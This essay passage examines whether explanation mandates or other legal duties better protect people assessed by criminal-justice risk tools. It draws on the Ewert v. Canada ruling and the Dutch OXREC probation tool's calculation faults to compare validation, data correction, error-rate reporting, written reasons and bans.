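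Garrett and Rudin would consider an exception for a black box that is much more accurate, and they can imagine a national security reason for keeping a model secret, provided that independent researchers vet it. When a black box qualifies on accuracy, they would accept post-hoc explanations of its results. This is the weakest part of their proposal, because the same article calls such explanations misleading and inappropriate in criminal justice. A better condition would be to let the defence have the model rerun with disputed entries changed. The exception should also expire after a few years, so that the government has to show again that no readable model can do the job.

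## Would other legal duties protect people better than explanation?

A readable model can still be wrong about a person, and knowing how it reached a score does not prove the mistake. To get a parole refusal reversed, a prisoner needs evidence about his own case. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations cannot supply this evidence, and they define three kinds that can. If they are right, lawmakers might protect people better by requiring agencies to test their tools, correct their records or give their own reasons for decisions.

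### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by two standards. It is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the decision-maker wants to know, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Nobody can know that at the hearing. It is epistemically correct if it follows from the true risk for people with the same facts in their files. For a parole board, that means:

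refuse parole if P(reoffends | facts about the prisoner) > τ

Here τ is the highest risk the board will accept. In practice, the board has only a model's estimate of the probability and a file that may contain mistakes, so its decision can fail the second standard as well as the first.

Suppose a board refuses parole to anyone whose risk of reoffending within two years is above 40%. A man of 34 scores 46%. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that he would have scored 39% at 35. He objects that one year cannot matter so much, and that the board should treat him the same as an otherwise identical man of 35. Even if he is right, he has shown only that the model is wrong about one of them, and it may have scored the 35-year-old too low.

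LIME has the same weakness. If it gave a positive weight to completing a course, implying that courses make people more dangerous, the prisoner could reasonably conclude that the model's estimates were wrong for some prisoners like him. But his own risk might still be above 40%. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict between an explanation and common sense shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. Most models make errors somewhere, so the board has little reason to change its decision.

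He would have a better argument if equally good models disagreed about him, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the agency trains its model 20 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 13 of the models put him above 40% while 7 put him below. One of these groups must be wrong, so:

share of models wrong about him ≥ min(13/20, 7/20) = 35%

The board cannot tell from the calculation which group of models is wrong. The board could reply that most of the models favor refusal, and he could answer that it had no good reason to prefer its model to the seven that favor release. Freiesleben and colleagues want agencies to report such disagreement and to draw the alternative models at random, without regard to the person's file, so that an agency cannot choose models that give the same result as its own.

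A wrong entry is stronger evidence. The man's file lists three disciplinary reports, but one belongs to another prisoner with the same surname. The model gives him 37% when only his two reports are entered. Once he proves the mistake, the board can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. The researchers would make such challenges possible by showing people their data and letting them try a limited number of altered inputs, which they call what-if access.

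The last kind, overruling evidence, consists of facts that the model does not use but that would reverse the decision if considered. Suppose the man had a stroke last year and can barely walk, and the tool has no input for health. If people with both his record and his disability have a risk below 40%, the refusal followed from the facts in the model but not from all the facts. Since no model includes the stroke, he has to persuade the board that it lowers his risk enough. Overlooked facts can also count against a prisoner, such as a threat he made last week.

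Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence. A European prisoner could not rely on those rights, because the GDPR does not cover criminal sentences. Their framework also depends on a decision-maker that wants to follow its own rules and will listen to evidence that it has broken them. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

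### A readable model or a good justification?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue against legally requiring post-hoc explanations. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", because a second model supplies reasons that the first may not have used. In one of their examples, a clerk does not know why a judge granted parole, but notices that the successful prisoners had a high-school equivalency certificate and offers that as the reason. A prisoner who believed the clerk might study for a certificate that made no difference. If everyone released that morning had worn a blue t-shirt, an explanation algorithm could treat the t-shirt as an equally good reason.

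This is a fair criticism of LIME, but not of a what-if query, which returns the model's own output.

Like Garrett and Rudin, Babic and Cohen would make readable models the default without banning opaque ones everywhere. They are stricter about criminal justice, where they would give up "a little (or perhaps even a lot) of accuracy" to make the reasons visible. Giving up a lot of accuracy could mean detaining more people needlessly, but the studies of readable models suggest that courts would rarely have to make that choice with risk scores.

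Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, would instead change what an explanation has to contain. Górski calls technical explanations of credit scoring a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the law without helping the recipient. In earlier research, Górski and a colleague showed people legal texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced an AI, and the readers were unsure what to make of them. Górski wants courts to read the right to explanation as including a legal justification, which sets out the facts, the relevant law and the argument that connects them to the result. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski would hold a bank that uses a scoring system to a similar standard. Under this rule, a parole board would have to say why a 46% risk and the man's record justified refusal, and he could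 answer each point.

The two proposals differ on whether the stated reasons must be the real ones. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who tells Black defendants that they are getting longer sentences because they showed no remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each justification is acceptable on its own, yet the judge is discriminating. Babic and Cohen concede that the law cannot always demand a judge's real motives, because judges may not know them. But they think the law should demand the real reasons for a readable model's output, because those are available.

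They are right about any part of a decision that depends on a score. Górski's standard is still useful for the rest, because explaining a model can't show why a board thought a given risk was too high. The standard becomes riskier if a language model drafts the justification, because language models can usually justify either outcome. Górski is exploring this kind of drafting, with added logical rules.

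### Two failures that explanations would not have prevented

Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) prisoner in Canada, challenged five psychological and statistical tests that the prison service used to assess him. According to Law Times' *Correctional Services breaching obligations by relying on tools without confirming validity*, he argued that the developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people and that no research confirmed they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole and escorted leave.

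In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Correctional Service of Canada had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. An explanation would not have helped Ewert prove his point about the tests, because even a perfect account of how his answers produced his score would look the same whether or not the test worked for Indigenous people. Checking this requires comparing Indigenous prisoners' scores with what they later did.

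The Canadian court put that burden on the agency, while the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* only required a warning that nobody had validated COMPAS in the state. The Canadian approach protects prisoners better, but Ewert had to fight for many years to establish it. He won a declaration that the service had broken the law, which does not by itself undo any decision based on the tests. In effect, the service had to review the tests or stop using them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018).

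The Netherlands had a local validation study for its probation tool, OXREC, but the tool still failed. Probation staff used it to estimate the risk that a suspect or convicted person would reoffend within two years, and considered the result when advising prosecutors and judges. The Dutch justice inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the software had calculated the risk incorrectly ever since staff began using it in 2018. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, and used the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571.

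Inspectors ran the possible combinations of answers through the calculation with and without the faults. They estimated that the risk category for general reoffending was wrong in about 21% of cases, too low in 14% and too high in 7%. They did not examine how these errors affected the advice or any sentences.

OXREC's formula was public, and the inspectorate considered it fairly simple. Anyone with the formula and a person's file could have redone the calculation, but the faults went unnoticed for years.

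The formula came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. When its developer tested it on Dutch probation cases, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The predicted risks were also too high, so the developer lowered everyone's score in the same way. The study found a real problem, but testing the formula could not reveal that the probation service's own software had swapped two versions of the formula.

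### What each duty would catch

The table shows which of four kinds of fault each duty would reveal. The last row covers the most reliable form of explanation, a record of how a readable model calculated the person's score.

| Duty | Wrong entry in one file | Swapped formulas | Tool that works badly for one group | Proxy for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent local validation | No | Only if it tests the software in use | Yes, if it covers that group | Not by itself |
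| Access to data and correction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Publishing error rates by group | No | Probably, if prisoners are one of the groups | Yes | Shows a disparity, not its cause |
| Official's own written reasons | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely |
| Full calculation of each score | Shows its effect | Yes, if someone checks | No | Shows the input, not its link to race |

A right to correct data may not fix a misleading input, because an entry can be accurate and still mean something different from what it meant in the data used to build the formula. In the Swedish data, a person counted as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children. A mother at home who checked her file would see "working", agree, and not know that the formula's estimate of the effect of work was based on paid jobs. Definitions differed for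 11 of the 13 inputs.

She also could not correct an entry that OXREC did not have. It had no way to record a serious mental illness and treated everyone as having none, so its estimates were too low for people who had one. It also gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners with such a background.

Publishing error rates would have been a better way to find the swapped formulas. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should reoffend. Comparing predictions with outcomes would probably have shown that the predicted risks were too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. Lawmakers who require error rates by race and sex should therefore also require them for the groups that a tool treats differently.

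Such figures are less precise for small groups. If a tool labels 40 Indigenous prisoners high risk and 12 reoffend, the observed rate is 30%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%.

A duty on officials to write their own reasons works only if they exercise their own judgement. Dutch probation staff could depart from the risk assessment tool OXREC if they gave reasons, but an internal podcast told them that their judgement without it was no better than tossing a coin. After the tool's faults came to light, the justice ministry regretted that nobody could establish whether they had changed the advice. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains that advice rests on human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

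A better rule would require officials to record their own estimate before they see the score, and then note any change. If someone later found a fault in the software, the agency would know to start by reviewing the cases where officials had changed their estimates, although the rule would not help reveal the fault itself.

A ban removes every fault in a tool, including undiscovered ones, but not the mistakes that officials make without it. The Dutch probation service paused its risk tool, OXREC, on 12 February 2026 and plans to bring it back once the problems are fixed. During the pause, staff continued to assess people with a structured questionnaire, and a second colleague could review the advice. This shows that the service could work without OXREC, but not whether its advice improved. In Green and Chen's experiments, most people predicted more accurately with a risk score than without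 one, so a ban could replace a tool's measurable errors with a larger number of unrecorded human errors.

Bans also need clear boundaries. The EU's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling applies only to AI systems. The inspectorate considers OXREC to be AI under the EU's law, while Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine where traditional statistics end and AI begins. If a ban covers only AI, an agency might be able to make the same prediction from the same data with a simpler formula.

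Lawmakers could avoid this by banning particular uses, whatever the technology. Roberts (2026) notes in *Critical Case Studies*, published by the American Council on Criminal Justice, that the same technology can raise different questions depending on its purpose, the people it affects and the available oversight. A conditional ban might forbid the use of any tool in parole decisions until an independent body had validated it on local prisoners and tested the installed software. That would have stopped OXREC in 2018 and spared Ewert from having to sue.

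### Do these duties make explanation unnecessary?

Several of these duties work only if someone knows what went into the score. The prisoner who had a stroke cannot complain that the tool left out his health unless he knows its inputs. A parole board that reads "46%" and then holds two violent convictions against him may count them twice, because the score may already include them. A court also needs to know the inputs to decide whether a prediction rests solely on profiling. A supporter of mandates can therefore argue that explanation is part of these protections rather than an alternative to them.

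This is a good reply, but it supports only some kinds of explanation. These tasks require a list of the inputs with definitions, the person's own data, and the model's result when an entry changes. None of them requires SHAP credits or a language model's account of its reasoning. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a right to explanation could include what-if access, so part of their disagreement with supporters of the right is about what "explanation" covers.

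The reply does not work for validation or error rates, which a researcher can measure without knowing the formula, as long as the results come from the tool the agency actually uses. Knowing the inputs matters when the tool fails and someone has to find out why. An agency with little money should therefore test whether a tool works before paying for software to explain its scores.

### Can an explanation make a bad practice look acceptable?

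Critics of mandates may also worry that explanations will protect practices that the state should stop. The prisoner in the example can argue about whether his risk is above 40%, but an explanation of his score may lead him to accept that a parole board should use such a threshold at all. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately limit their framework in this way, holding decision-makers to their own principles. They recognise that people may have ethical grounds to reject those principles, but leave those grounds aside.

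The Dublin experiment gives the worry some support, since even a general description of how an AI worked made people less inclined to appeal. Babic and Cohen suggest that the effect may not last if the explanations are insincere, because people lose trust once they discover this, though a defendant with a single case may never discover it.

OXREC shows how little openness can achieve on its own. Two of its inputs were income and a neighbourhood score, which the inspectorate said could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. In 2020 the Dutch professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the tool might lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service decided there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or prevent it. Staff used the tool for more than five years after that, and the inspectorate still described the service as transparent.

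Secrecy would have made the problem harder to see, because critics need to know that a tool uses neighbourhood before they can object to it. A validation certificate could also make a bad practice look respectable, just as an explanation could. The risk is most serious where the law treats an explanation as enough to make a decision lawful. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating that explaining a score does not justify using it, and by giving an independent body the power to stop a tool even when the agency can explain every result.
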